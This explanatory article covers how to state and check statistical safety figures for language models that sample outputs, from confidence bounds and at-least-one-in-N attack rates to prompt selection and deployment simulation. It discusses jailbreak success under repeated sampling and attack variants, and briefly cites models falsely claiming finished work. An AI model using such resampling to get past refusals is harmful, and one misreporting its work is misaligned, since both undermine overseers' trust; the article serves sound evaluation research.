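# How to state and check statistical safety claims about language models that sample their outputs

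## Background: what a safety figure for a sampling model describes

A large language model continues a prompt by computing how likely each possible next piece of text is. In most products, the software then picks a piece at random, in proportion to those likelihoods. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal one time and harmful instructions another, even if the model hasn't changed. A safety figure, such as "0% harmful responses" or "fewer than 1 in 100", is meant to describe how often the harmful outcome happens. It is a claim about a probability, and nobody can check it without knowing which probability it refers to.

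### How a model draws a text

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands of tokens or more. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes generation as a loop. Given the prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The sampler draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. These steps repeat with the longer text until the sampler draws a special end-of-text token or the text reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it.

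Several settings change how a token is sampled. Suppose the model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. At temperature 1, the sampler uses these probabilities unchanged. At temperature T, it raises each to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 1, so the third token's probability falls to about 0.01% at temperature 0.5 and rises to about 7% at temperature 2. Top-k truncation keeps only the k most likely tokens, so with k = 2 the third token cannot be sampled. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. Greedy decoding, also called "temperature 0", takes the most likely token at every step.

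In theory, greedy decoding gives one fixed text per prompt, but in practice the text can vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this to server load. The server handles requests in batches, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the service. A different batch size makes the hardware add numbers in a different order, with slightly different rounding, which occasionally changes which token has the highest probability.

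A model's output distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns, under given settings, to all the texts it could produce for one prompt. The sampling protocol is everything that determines how outputs are produced, including temperature, truncation, the length limit, the system prompt and safeguards. Changing the protocol changes the output distribution even though the model's weights stay the same. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model on one prompt at two temperatures and saw no harmful outputs at 0.7 and four at 1.0.

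A tester of a commercial model may have little control over its sampling settings. According to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a reseller of model access, that model silently ignores any temperature, top-p or top-k value in a request. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, users cannot switch off that model's "thinking", the reasoning tokens it generates on the way to the visible answer, and separate safety classifiers can decline a request. For a service like this, the output distribution is that of the whole system, including the hidden reasoning and the filters.

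### The per-prompt harm probability

Fix a prompt, a sampling protocol and a judge, meaning the person, rule or model that labels an output harmful or harmless. Together they determine one number, the per-prompt harm probability p: the chance that the judge labels a freshly sampled output harmful. Written as a sum,

p = Σ P(y | x), over all texts y that the judge labels harmful,

where x is the prompt and P(y | x) is the probability of the text y.

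Suppose a model opens its reply to a dangerous request with a refusal 98% of the time and with "Sure" the other 2%. Half the continuations after "Sure" are harmful, as is one in a thousand after a refusal. The probability of a harmful reply is then p = 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 1.1%. Greedy decoding always picks the refusal and its most likely continuation, which is harmless, so a greedy test would report a 0% failure rate for a model that fails in about one of every ninety sampled replies.

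Real models show the same gap. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) gave four models 100 harmful requests, and no model gave a harmful greedy answer. They then followed the likelier branches of each model's possible replies and added up the probability of the harmful ones. The result was 0.004 for two Qwen2.5 models and 0.211 for Mistral-7B, and these are partial sums because they leave out the unlikely branches. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 outputs for each of 313 harmful requests at temperature 1. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy answer to 1.6% of the requests, but for 74.0% of them at least one of the 10,000 samples was harmful. For Olmo-3-7B the two shares were 0.3% and 17.9%. These shares count requests and are not values of p; a request with a p of about one in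 ten thousand can easily be counted. All of these are small open models, well behind the current commercial ones, so the sizes of the gaps may not carry over, but a greedy test of any model still checks only one text from the whole distribution.

Computing p exactly by listing every possible text and adding up the probabilities of the harmful ones is infeasible because there are too many texts. With a vocabulary of V tokens and a length of L, there are V^L possible texts. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and a length of 18 tokens, that number already exceeds 10^80, a common estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe. At 128 tokens, the limit in Nazeri and colleagues' experiments, it is around 10^601.

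Dropping the unlikely branches can leave most of the output distribution unexamined. If an analyst keeps enough branches to cover 99% of the probability at every step, the guaranteed coverage after 128 steps is 0.99^128, or about 28%, and the remaining 72% could in principle be anything. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, conclude that, without further knowledge of the distribution, sampling is the only practical way to learn about it.

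### Where chance enters

Output sampling is one source of randomness in a safety figure. The prompt that arrives is also random, and the judge's label often is too.

Prompts differ enormously in p. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewordings of a request could shift its harm probability by several orders of magnitude, so p for one wording is a poor guide to p for another. Averaging p over a set or distribution of prompts gives the one-shot rate, which an operator needs to predict harm across a day's traffic. The meaning of a test with no harmful outputs in 300 therefore depends on how the tester chose the prompts. If the tester sent one prompt 300 times, the result bears only on p for that prompt. If the tester drew 300 prompts at random from real traffic and sampled each once, the result bears on the one-shot rate, and the draw could have missed a few prompts with a very high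 p. The true number that a figure is meant to estimate is its target quantity, and readers cannot tell from "0 in 300" alone which target the tester had in mind.

The harm probability p also depends on the judge. A human judge, or a language model that itself samples, may label the same text harmful one time and harmless another, in which case p averages over that variation as well. More often the judge is consistent but its labels are debatable. In one of their experiments, Nazeri and colleagues asked a model for software to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi and used a list of three program names as the judge. One reply that counted as harmful warned that the act was illegal and then named Scapy, a general-purpose networking tool. The choice of cut-off also affects p. The judge that Angell and colleagues used gives scores from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted 0.75 and above as harmful.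 With a cut-off of 0.5, the same texts would have produced equal or higher harm probabilities. Drawing more samples reduces the random error in an estimate of p but does not correct a judge's consistent errors.

### Four statements about 0 harmful outputs in 300

Suppose a tester sends one prompt 300 times under a fixed protocol, the outputs are sampled independently, and the judge labels none of them harmful. What can the tester justifiably claim?

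A tester who writes "None of the 300 outputs was harmful, according to this judge" is reporting an observation about those outputs and makes no claim about output 301.

A reported harm probability of 0% is an estimate, the number of harmful outputs divided by the number of samples. It is almost certainly not the exact value of p. Plain temperature sampling gives every token some chance, so p can be exactly zero only if there is no text that the judge would label harmful. Seeing no harmful outputs is also weak evidence that p is very low: a model with p = 0.2% has about a 55% chance of producing none in 300 samples. Drug trials have long had the same problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers not to infer from zero detected events that a treatment is harmless, and to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked and how many patients they followed.

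"The harm probability is below 1%, with 95% confidence" is a confidence bound, a limit computed from samples by a method that is wrong at most a stated fraction of the time, here 5%. If 300 sampled outputs are all harmless, the exact limit is 0.99%. If the true harm probability were 0.99%, all 300 outputs would be harmless 5% of the time, and if it were higher, this would happen less often. Scholten and colleagues propose this type of bound for language models, instead of judging a model by one greedy output.

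A certified bound is a limit proved to hold under stated assumptions. The proof may still allow unlucky samples to make the bound wrong. The 0.99% bound is certified in this sense, provided the draws were independent and the tester fixed the protocol, the judge and the number of samples beforehand. Other certified bounds hold whichever samples are drawn. For example, suppose a tester with access to the model's token probabilities multiplies together those of one particular harmful text and gets 0.0004. The harm probability is then at least 0.04%, because it is the sum of the probabilities of all harmful texts, including this one.

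Nazeri and colleagues built a search on this principle. In one experiment on Llama 3.2 3B at temperature 1, with a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful outputs and gave a 95% interval for p from 0 to 5.2%, while their search proved that p was at least 4.25 × 10^-7. Such a lower bound disproves a claim that the model never produces harmful output. It doesn't show that the model is safe, because p could be far higher, and proving an upper bound is much harder.

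### What 95% confidence means

*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that the 95% refers to how often intervals from very many studies would contain the true value if all the assumptions behind them were correct. It therefore describes the method rather than any single interval, which either contains the true value or does not.

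Suppose a model's true p is 1.1% and 1,000 testers each draw 300 outputs. About 964 of them will see at least one harmful output and compute an upper bound above 1.5%, which is correct. The other 36 or so will see none and report that p is below 1%, which is false. The method errs about 3.6% of the time, within its 5% limit, but every tester who sees no harmful output reaches a false conclusion.

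A clean test does not by itself give a 95% probability that p is below 1%. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* attributes the mistake of thinking that it does to confusing what one knows before seeing the data with what one knows afterwards. Calculating that probability also requires a prior distribution, which states how plausible each value of p was before the test. A tester who considers all values of p from 0 to 1 equally plausible, and then sees 300 clean outputs, gets a probability of about 95.1% that p is below 1%. This is close to the confidence level because of that choice of prior. A tester with good reason to think that models of this kind usually fail 1.1% of the time should arrive at a much lower probability.

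A 95% confidence level also doesn't mean that 95% of outputs are safe, or that a repeat of the test would probably find no harmful outputs. With p = 0.2%, a second batch of 300 has a 45% chance of containing at least one. The confidence level also assumes that nobody selected the result because it was favorable. With p = 1.1%, a tester who runs the 300-sample test twenty times has about an even chance of getting at least one run with no harmful outputs, and publishing only that run would report a false bound.

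Readers of a safety figure will probably get some of this wrong. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how people read statistical results. In one of them, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95% interval. Only about 2% rejected all six, and experience made no meaningful difference. Other researchers have criticised that questionnaire, but later surveys found similar difficulties.

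### Why small rates matter

A harm probability that looks negligible for one query can produce many harmful outputs at scale. Angell and colleagues point out that if a service handles a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, the operator should expect one harmful output a day on average. The chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − (1 − 10^-6)^1,000,000, or about 63%, so more than a third of days pass without any. At two billion queries a day, the same rate means about 2,000 harmful outputs daily.

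If the toy test's 300 clean outputs came from 300 prompts drawn at random from the service's own traffic, the bound of 0.99% applies to the one-shot rate. At a million queries a day, that bound still allows up to 9,900 harmful outputs daily. To lower the bound to one in a million by plain sampling, the tester would need about three million outputs, none of them harmful.

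## Choosing the quantity to report

The same labelled outputs can support several safety figures, and two of them can differ by a factor of sixty. An operator who wants to know how many harmful outputs to expect next month needs a different figure from a security team worried about someone resending a request all night. The tester should choose the quantity before choosing the prompts and the number of samples, because both depend on it.

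Every candidate quantity starts from the per-prompt harm probability p. The simplest is the one-shot rate, the average of p over the prompts. The others are the number of prompts that fail at least once in N attempts, p for only the worst prompts, the number of failures per million uses, and a measure that weights each failure by how bad it is.

### From one attempt to N attempts

Suppose someone sends the same prompt N times. One output is harmless with probability 1 − p. If the outputs are independent, all N are harmless with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one harmful output is

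1 − (1 − p)^N.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of p = 1%, where 90 attempts have about a 60% chance of at least one success, even though no single attempt has become more effective. Averaging over K prompts gives the at-least-one-in-N rate, which papers often write as ASR@N:

R(N) = (1/K) Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^N], over the prompts i = 1 to K.

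R(1) is the one-shot rate. For larger N, R(N) is still a share of prompts, so an R(100) of 50% does not mean that half of the outputs were harmful.

The averaging has to come last, because putting the average p into the first formula can give a badly wrong answer. For example, two models can both have a one-shot rate of 1% when every prompt fails 1% of the time in model A, while in model B 1% of prompts always fail and the others never do.

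| Quantity | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot rate | 1% | 1% |
| Expected harmful outputs in a million ordinary uses | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| At-least-one-in-10 rate | 9.6% | 1% |
| At-least-one-in-100 rate | 63% | 1% |
| Highest per-prompt harm probability | 1% | 100% |
| Average p over the worst 5% of prompts | 1% | 20% |

Suppose model A has a 1% chance of failing each time it responds to any prompt, while model B always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. A test that samples each prompt once cannot distinguish them. Repeating a prompt gives model A another chance to fail, but model B's first output already shows whether it will fail on that prompt. An operator could therefore remove every failure of model B by blocking 1% of prompts, whereas model A has no especially bad prompts to block.

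Models A and B are the two extremes. For any model with one-shot rate r, R(N) is at least r, because extra attempts never undo a success. It is at most 1 − (1 − r)^N, because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^N flattens as p grows, so variation in p lowers the average. A one-shot rate of 1% is therefore compatible with an R(100) anywhere from 1% to 63%, and an R(100) of 50% is compatible with a one-shot rate anywhere from 0.7% to 50%.

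Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 harmful requests, unaltered, to the small model Llama 2-7B 100 times. Their strictest procedure, a language-model judge, found at least one success for half of the requests. With only one output per request, the same judge found none. They point out that the 50% does not itself estimate the per-attempt probability.

"At least one in 100" can also refer to 100 different prompts sent once each. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the aggregate risk and computes it as 1 minus the product of all the (1 − p_i). For 100 randomly drawn prompts, it averages 63% for both model A and model B. A reader who confuses the two meanings would think model B far safer or far more dangerous than it is.

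In practice the tester doesn't know p and has n outputs per prompt, c of them harmful. The obvious estimate puts c/n in place of p, but on average it comes out too low for N above 1, again because the curve flattens. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe an alternative from code-generation testing:

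1 − C(n − c, N) / C(n, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The result is the share of all possible groups of N outputs, taken from the n, that include a harmful one. With 2 harmful outputs in 10 and N = 5, it gives 1 − 56/252, or 78%, against 67% for the obvious estimate. Over many repeated tests the combinatorial estimate is right on average. It needs n to be at least N, and going further takes a model of how p varies between prompts, which belongs with the estimation of rare failures.

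### 0.89 against 0.31

In 2023, Huang and colleagues presented a way to get harmful answers from a model by changing only its sampling settings. They tested it on Llama 2 13B Chat against an established method that optimises the prompt. They reported attack success rates of 0.89 for the new method and 0.31 for the old one, and concluded that the new method was more effective. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined the experimental set-up and found that the two numbers measured different things.

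For the new method, Huang and colleagues drew 8 outputs under each of 49 combinations of settings, or 392 outputs per request. A scoring model selected the most promising output, and the judge labelled that one. For the old method, they optimised each prompt over 500 steps and then drew a single output under one fixed setting. The 0.89 is therefore, in effect, the rate of at least one success in 392 attempts, while the 0.31 is the success rate for a single attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a request with p = 1% would have a 98% chance (1 − 0.99^392) of at least one success in 392 attempts. If all requests had the same p, about 0.56% would be enough to produce the reported 0.89.

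The comparison leaves open whether the old method is better. Its single output came at the end of a long optimisation, which counting outputs ignores. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that takes 392 of the 500 prompts the old method builds during optimisation and counts a success if any of them works.

They use such cases to derive two conditions that are together sufficient for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that it makes sense to compare the target quantities. The second, measurement validity, is that each reported rate is a valid measurement of its target, which depends on the prompts and the judge. They illustrate the first with a medical trial. Nobody would call a new treatment superior because its two-year survival rate was higher than the old treatment's three-year rate. Enrolling more patients would narrow the confidence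 intervals around both rates without making the rates comparable.

To state a target quantity fully, in their account, a tester must specify what counts as success, which population of harmful goals the test represents, the conditions and resources of the attack, and the rule that turns many attempts into one verdict per goal. Tests can meet this condition with different procedures. For example, a test for toxic language in Canada needs different prompts in English and French, but the results can be comparable if both use the same definition of toxicity.

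The rule for combining attempts also matters for baselines, because an attack that gets 50 attempts per request needs to be compared with a baseline that gets the same number. A large study by Chu and colleagues gave 17 attack methods about 50 attempts per request but gave the unaltered requests only one. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unaltered request to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, at least one output succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best attack method in the original study had reached 88%, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. The 5-point gap means little, because the judges were not identical and the temperature was an unusually high 2.0.

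Readers can't always tell from a metric's name which quantity was measured. Chouldechova and colleagues found "Top-1" used both for the share of requests on which at least one of several attacks succeeds and for the success rate of the single best attack across all requests. Some papers require every attempt to succeed, rather than at least one. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a prompt as a success only if the attack works on all k repeats, so the rate falls as k rises. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security test for AI agents, includes a similar measure. It estimates the chance that all k independent trials of a task succeed as C(c, k)/C(n, k), from c successes in n trials. Under an all-of-10 rule, model A would score practically zero and model B 1%, the reverse of their order under an at-least-one-in-10 rule.

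### Why rankings reverse as N grows

In model A, every prompt fails 1% of the time, while in model C, 2% of prompts always fail and the rest never do. On a single attempt, C's failure rate is twice A's. With N = 2 attempts at the same prompt, the chance of at least one failure is almost equal, at 1.99% for A and 2% for C. A is worse at N = 3, and at N = 100 its rate is 63% while C's is still 2%.

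With real models, p varies across prompts, but the mechanism is the same. A prompt with p = 1/N has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in N attempts, so R(N) is roughly the share of prompts whose p is above 1/N. The one-shot rate depends mostly on the prompts that fail often, while R(10,000) depends on how many prompts have p above about 1/10,000, so a model can have a low one-shot rate and a high R(10,000).

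Angell and colleagues found that which of two models fails on fewer requests can depend on how many times each request is sampled. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied on greedy answers. Under repeated sampling, Llama at first failed on fewer requests than Qwen, but beyond 1,000 samples per request it failed on more. After 10,000 samples, Llama had failed on 74.0% of requests and Qwen on 63.9%.

The ranking of attack methods can also change with the number of attempts, N. Feng and colleagues tested two methods on GPT-4.1-mini with 159 harmful requests. The method that makes small random changes to the text succeeded on fewer requests at the first attempt than the one that uses a specially trained model, but on more by N = 15. At N = 1,000, the random changes succeeded on 92.6% of requests and the trained model on 75.2%.

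Nguyen and colleagues report a reversal that is harder to interpret. One method succeeded on 64% of requests when allowed up to 25 outputs per request, while another, allowed only one, succeeded on 32%. When both were allowed up to five, the first method's success rate fell to 16% and the second's rose to 66%. But this change also cut the first method from five separate searches to one, so, as the researchers say, their experiment cannot isolate the effect of the number of outputs.

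No single number of attempts, N, gives the ranking, so Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting success against N. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) says testers should fix the values of N before the test and report the results for all of them. Otherwise a developer who has seen the curve can publish only the result at N = 1, and an attack researcher only the result at N = 10,000, because those points look best for them. The survey also warns against treating the curve as a property of the model alone. Near-identical repeats, independently varied prompts and attempts that adapt to earlier refusals produce different curves. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N applies only to independent attempts with a constant success probability p.

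### Which decision each quantity serves

An operator planning for ordinary use needs the one-shot rate on the service's own traffic. Multiplying it by a million gives the expected number of failures per million uses, which is easier to weigh against the cost of moderation staff or an extra filter. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) uses this conversion to compare two small open models, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B, on 90 prompts with 100 outputs each. When only outputs that the judge labelled harmful counted as failures, the expected numbers per 100,000 uses were 5,361 for Gemma and 1,262 for GPT-OSS, a ratio of 4.25. Adding all other answers that should have been refusals raised the ratio to 11.37. Adding gibberish as well, which GPT-OSS produced fairly often, lowered it to 2.49. The prompts came from a safety benchmark,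 so these rates apply to requests of that kind and would greatly overstate the harm in everyday conversations.

Broadwater presents the conversion as an approximation that assumes independent uses. The expected number of failures is the same without that assumption, but the spread around it can change. Suppose a million uses consist of a thousand randomly drawn prompts, each sent a thousand times. Model A's total would have a standard deviation of about 100 around 10,000. Model B's would have a standard deviation of about 3,100, because its total depends on how many of its always-failing prompts are among the thousand. An operator whose users copy prompts from one another should expect some months with many more failures than average.

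The one-shot rate is the wrong number to report for a persistent attacker. Feng and colleagues argue that attackers can automate thousands of parallel attempts and need only one success, so the rate at large N better reflects operational risk. This argument is convincing when the attacker has cheap access and can recognise a useful answer. It is less convincing when the service limits requests or closes accounts after repeated refusals, or when the attacker cannot tell working instructions from wrong ones and so gains little from one good answer among a thousand. A tester who reports R(1,000) should say who could make a thousand attempts, and how. The large-N rate also does not predict harm from ordinary use, because very different one-shot rates are consistent with the same large-N rate.

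An attacker can also vary the method between attempts. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested 36 variants of one attack on Mistral-7B, using 100 harmful requests. The best variant succeeded on 81% of the requests and the average variant on 16%, but for every request, at least one variant succeeded. A researcher choosing an attack tool may care about the best variant, and the average shows how typical that result is. For a defender deciding what to patch, they recommend the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeds. This at-least-one rate can only grow as the tester adds variants, so it should be reported with the number of variants.

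Some decisions don't require a rate. If a developer claims that a model never gives instructions for a certain weapon, one verified output that does so refutes the claim, regardless of how many attempts it took or how the tester found the prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of adversarial testing an "existence proof" and exempt it from their condition because it isn't meant as a measurement. Such an output provides almost no information about how often the model fails, and a search that finds none doesn't establish that the model never gives the instructions.

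A team looking for dangerous prompts needs the upper end of the distribution of p. The obvious measure is the maximum, the largest p among n sampled prompts, which Jones and colleagues call the worst-query risk. It depends heavily on n, since a bigger test set is more likely to include a prompt with a very high p. A high quantile has the same meaning whatever the value of n. For example, one prompt in a thousand has a p above the 99.9th percentile. Jones and colleagues also use the share of prompts whose p exceeds a threshold, which they call the behavior frequency. With a threshold of 50%, this is the share of prompts that a malicious user could pass on to others and expect to usually work. It is zero for model A and 1% for model B.

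Estimates of the maximum are prone to error. If a tester draws 10 outputs for each of 1,000 prompts from model A, there is a 98.6% chance that at least one prompt will produce two or more harmful outputs, giving an estimated p of 20% or higher when the true maximum is 1%. The tester should therefore draw new samples for the prompts with the highest estimates before reporting anything about them.

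An average over the worst prompts is less sensitive to one unlucky case. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 models and had three language models score the severity of harm in the answers. They computed each model's mean risk score and its mean over the worst 5% of prompts, which is called conditional value at risk in finance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.449 against 0.463, but a higher score on its worst prompts, 3.78 against 3.50. Abhishek and colleagues propose excluding any model whose worst-5% score exceeds a set tolerance, whatever its mean. The choice of measure matters less in their results than their argument suggests, because both measures rank the 11 models in the same order except for that pair. The rule would matter more for models like A and B, which have equal means.

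All the rates so far treat a rude joke and a working bomb recipe as one failure each. A severity-weighted loss gives each output y a severity score s(y) and averages it over the output distribution:

L = Σ P(y | x) s(y), over all texts y,

and then over prompts. Suppose one model produces 100 harmful outputs per million uses, each with severity 1, and another produces 2, each with severity 100. The second has a failure rate fifty times lower and twice the expected loss. This is the right kind of quantity for choosing between models or safeguards whose failures differ in kind. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports such a difference. A reasoning model graded answers on a four-level scale that combined severity with the likelihood of real-world harm, and models trained with the new method produced less severe content when they did fail. A binary failure rate would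 have missed that improvement.

The weights in a combined harm score are hard to justify. *Expected Harm* (Chen, Tam and colleagues, 2026) multiplies severity by the probability that a user can carry out the harmful act, given the model's answer. This is sensible in principle, because instructions that require a laboratory endanger fewer people than instructions that require a kitchen. But the paper scores severity from 1 to 5, so at equal probability a catastrophe counts only five times as much as a minor harm, and nobody has data that would establish the true ratio. Nguyen and colleagues advise reporting compliance, severity and attack cost separately rather than as one score. A tester can do this by giving the expected number of failures per million uses at each severity level, so that readers can apply their own weights.

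## Choosing the prompts and the setting they stand for

Failure rates and severity scores are averages over prompts, so they depend on the mix of prompts as well as on the model and the sampling protocol. Suppose a model has a harm probability of 20% on expertly worded harmful requests and 0.01% on everything else. A test containing only expert requests gives a one-shot rate of 20%. On a live service where one message in 10,000 is such a request, the one-shot rate is 0.0001 × 20% + 0.9999 × 0.01%, or about 0.012%. Each figure is correct for its own mix of prompts, although they differ by a factor of about 1,700.

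The prompt distribution is the population from which the tester draws prompts. A confidence interval can account for random variation in which prompts are drawn, but it cannot correct for a prompt distribution that differs from the population the claim is about.

The choice of prompts often makes comparisons between kinds of harm misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a benchmark may set a novice-level test on adult content and a graduate-level test on hate speech, so a gap between the two scores may reflect only the difficulty of the prompts. The comparison makes sense if both sets of prompts represent the harmful requests that users send.

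Testers write their prompts, collect ones that have already caused failures, generate them at random, or replay real conversations.

### Hand-written requests

Writing prompts by hand takes little effort and lets a tester cover a harm that no user has attempted yet. But a hand-written list is not a random draw from any population, so the average over it describes only that list. The list can also include prompts that don't request anything harmful. In their large study, Chu and colleagues used 160 "harmful" prompts, ten for each of 16 kinds of policy violation. With one output per unaltered prompt, they reported success rates from 31% for Llama 2 7B Chat to 52% for Vicuna 7B, and up to 94% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined the prompts and found that many were harmless to answer. For example, one of the adult content prompts is a question about how the paid subscription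 model of adult websites works.

Chouldechova and colleagues checked each of the ten prompts on political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering would clearly break the policy for one prompt and clearly comply for two, while the other seven were borderline. Most of the ten are phrased as questions about whether the model "can" do something. Llama 3 responded to a prompt about policy proposals for a candidate by requesting more details, and it refused the one clearly forbidden prompt. A model that refuses that prompt and answers the other nine would score 90% if the judge counted every answer as a success. Chu and colleagues had reported rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented them as failures to enforce an explicit ban. The 83% for repeated plain requests and the 88% for the best attack method, compared earlier,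 come from the same 160 prompts, so neither reliably measures how often Llama 2 gives harmful help.

If a share v of the prompts is valid, the true rate on those is a, and the model answers every invalid prompt, a judge that counts all the answers to invalid prompts as harmful gives a measured rate of v × a + (1 − v). With v = 80% and a = 5%, that is 24%. If the judge instead correctly counts those answers as harmless, the measured rate is 4%, which is too low. To avoid both errors, the tester has to check beforehand that full compliance with each prompt would break the stated rule.

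### Prompts selected because they caused failures

OpenAI tests new models on "challenging prompts", taken from real conversations in which its existing models did not respond well. In the system card for GPT-5.4, the safety report that accompanies the model, OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic. The prompts are useful for checking whether a new model has overcome known weaknesses. To estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, one would also need to know how common such prompts are and how often the model fails on all the others.

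This kind of selection also favours new models over old ones. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of prompts, and their failures are unrelated. If the tester collects the prompts on which the old model failed, the old model fails on all of them and the new one on about 10%, though neither is safer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges this effect for a fixed set of attack prompts designed to defeat earlier models, and calls those models' lower refusal rates "expected". Half of the set came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. That half shows whether Astra's resistance extends beyond the attacks it trained on, but the comparison with older models still favours Astra.

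### Prompts from a random generator

A tester can define a random process that writes the prompts instead of picking them by hand. The prompt distribution is then explicit, and anyone can draw more prompts from it. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) do this in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* with a method called RareTrap. It uses the vocabulary and embeddings of a "surrogate" language model, where embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. RareTrap draws 200 random numbers from a normal distribution and uses a fixed set of matrices to turn them into 40 points in the surrogate's embedding space. It then replaces each point with the nearest token and sends the resulting 40-token string, which need not form a sentence, to the model under test.

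Eshra and colleagues estimated how often such a prompt makes a model write at least 20,000 tokens or repeat itself almost completely. For open models they used greedy decoding, so the prompts were the only intended source of randomness. With the small model Qwen3-0.6B as surrogate, the probability of a 20,000-token answer ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. They tested two commercial models with the providers' usual sampling and set them to reason at length. The probability was 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

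Each of these numbers estimates an exactly defined probability, but the definition includes the surrogate. For Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimate was 54.5% when the model served as its own surrogate and 0.93% when Qwen3-0.6B did. Eshra and colleagues explain that a new surrogate changes the quantity being measured, and they call their results "controlled reference measures, not [...] estimates of deployment prevalence". The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the prompts don't resemble customers' messages.

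RareTrap gives a common measure for comparing models, although the size of a difference may also depend on the surrogate. Qwen3.8-27B was 55 times as likely as Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to produce a 20,000-token answer with one surrogate and 13 times as likely with another.

### Replaying real conversations

For predicting harm in ordinary use, the natural source of prompts is ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study that OpenAI published in June, replayed old ChatGPT conversations with a new model. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

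1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message and discard the rest.
2. Let the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the live service.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the judge's instructions for each kind, and count. The share of replies that show a behaviour is the forecast of its rate after release.
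5. After release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model, and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work the model had not done. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data, and Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and conversations with attached files. The results therefore describe only part of the real traffic.

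Here are some of the results for GPT-5.4, all in failures per 100,000 replies:

| Category | Challenging prompts | Previous model in use | Simulation forecast | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21,000 | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 6,700 | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5,700 | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0 | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
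| Calculator hacking | not tested | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The failure rate for harassment was about 330 times higher on the benchmark's challenging prompts than in real use. The same benchmark produced no failures for extremism, even though the extremism failure rate in real use had risen about fivefold since the previous model.

A developer may only want to know whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the two methods on 27 cases, covering nine categories across three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13, and the challenging prompts in 7. Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts were ties, because no model failed on any extremism prompt. For the 14 smaller changes, neither method did much better than chance, with 8 and 9 correct. Two of the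 three releases had already happened when the researchers ran the simulation.

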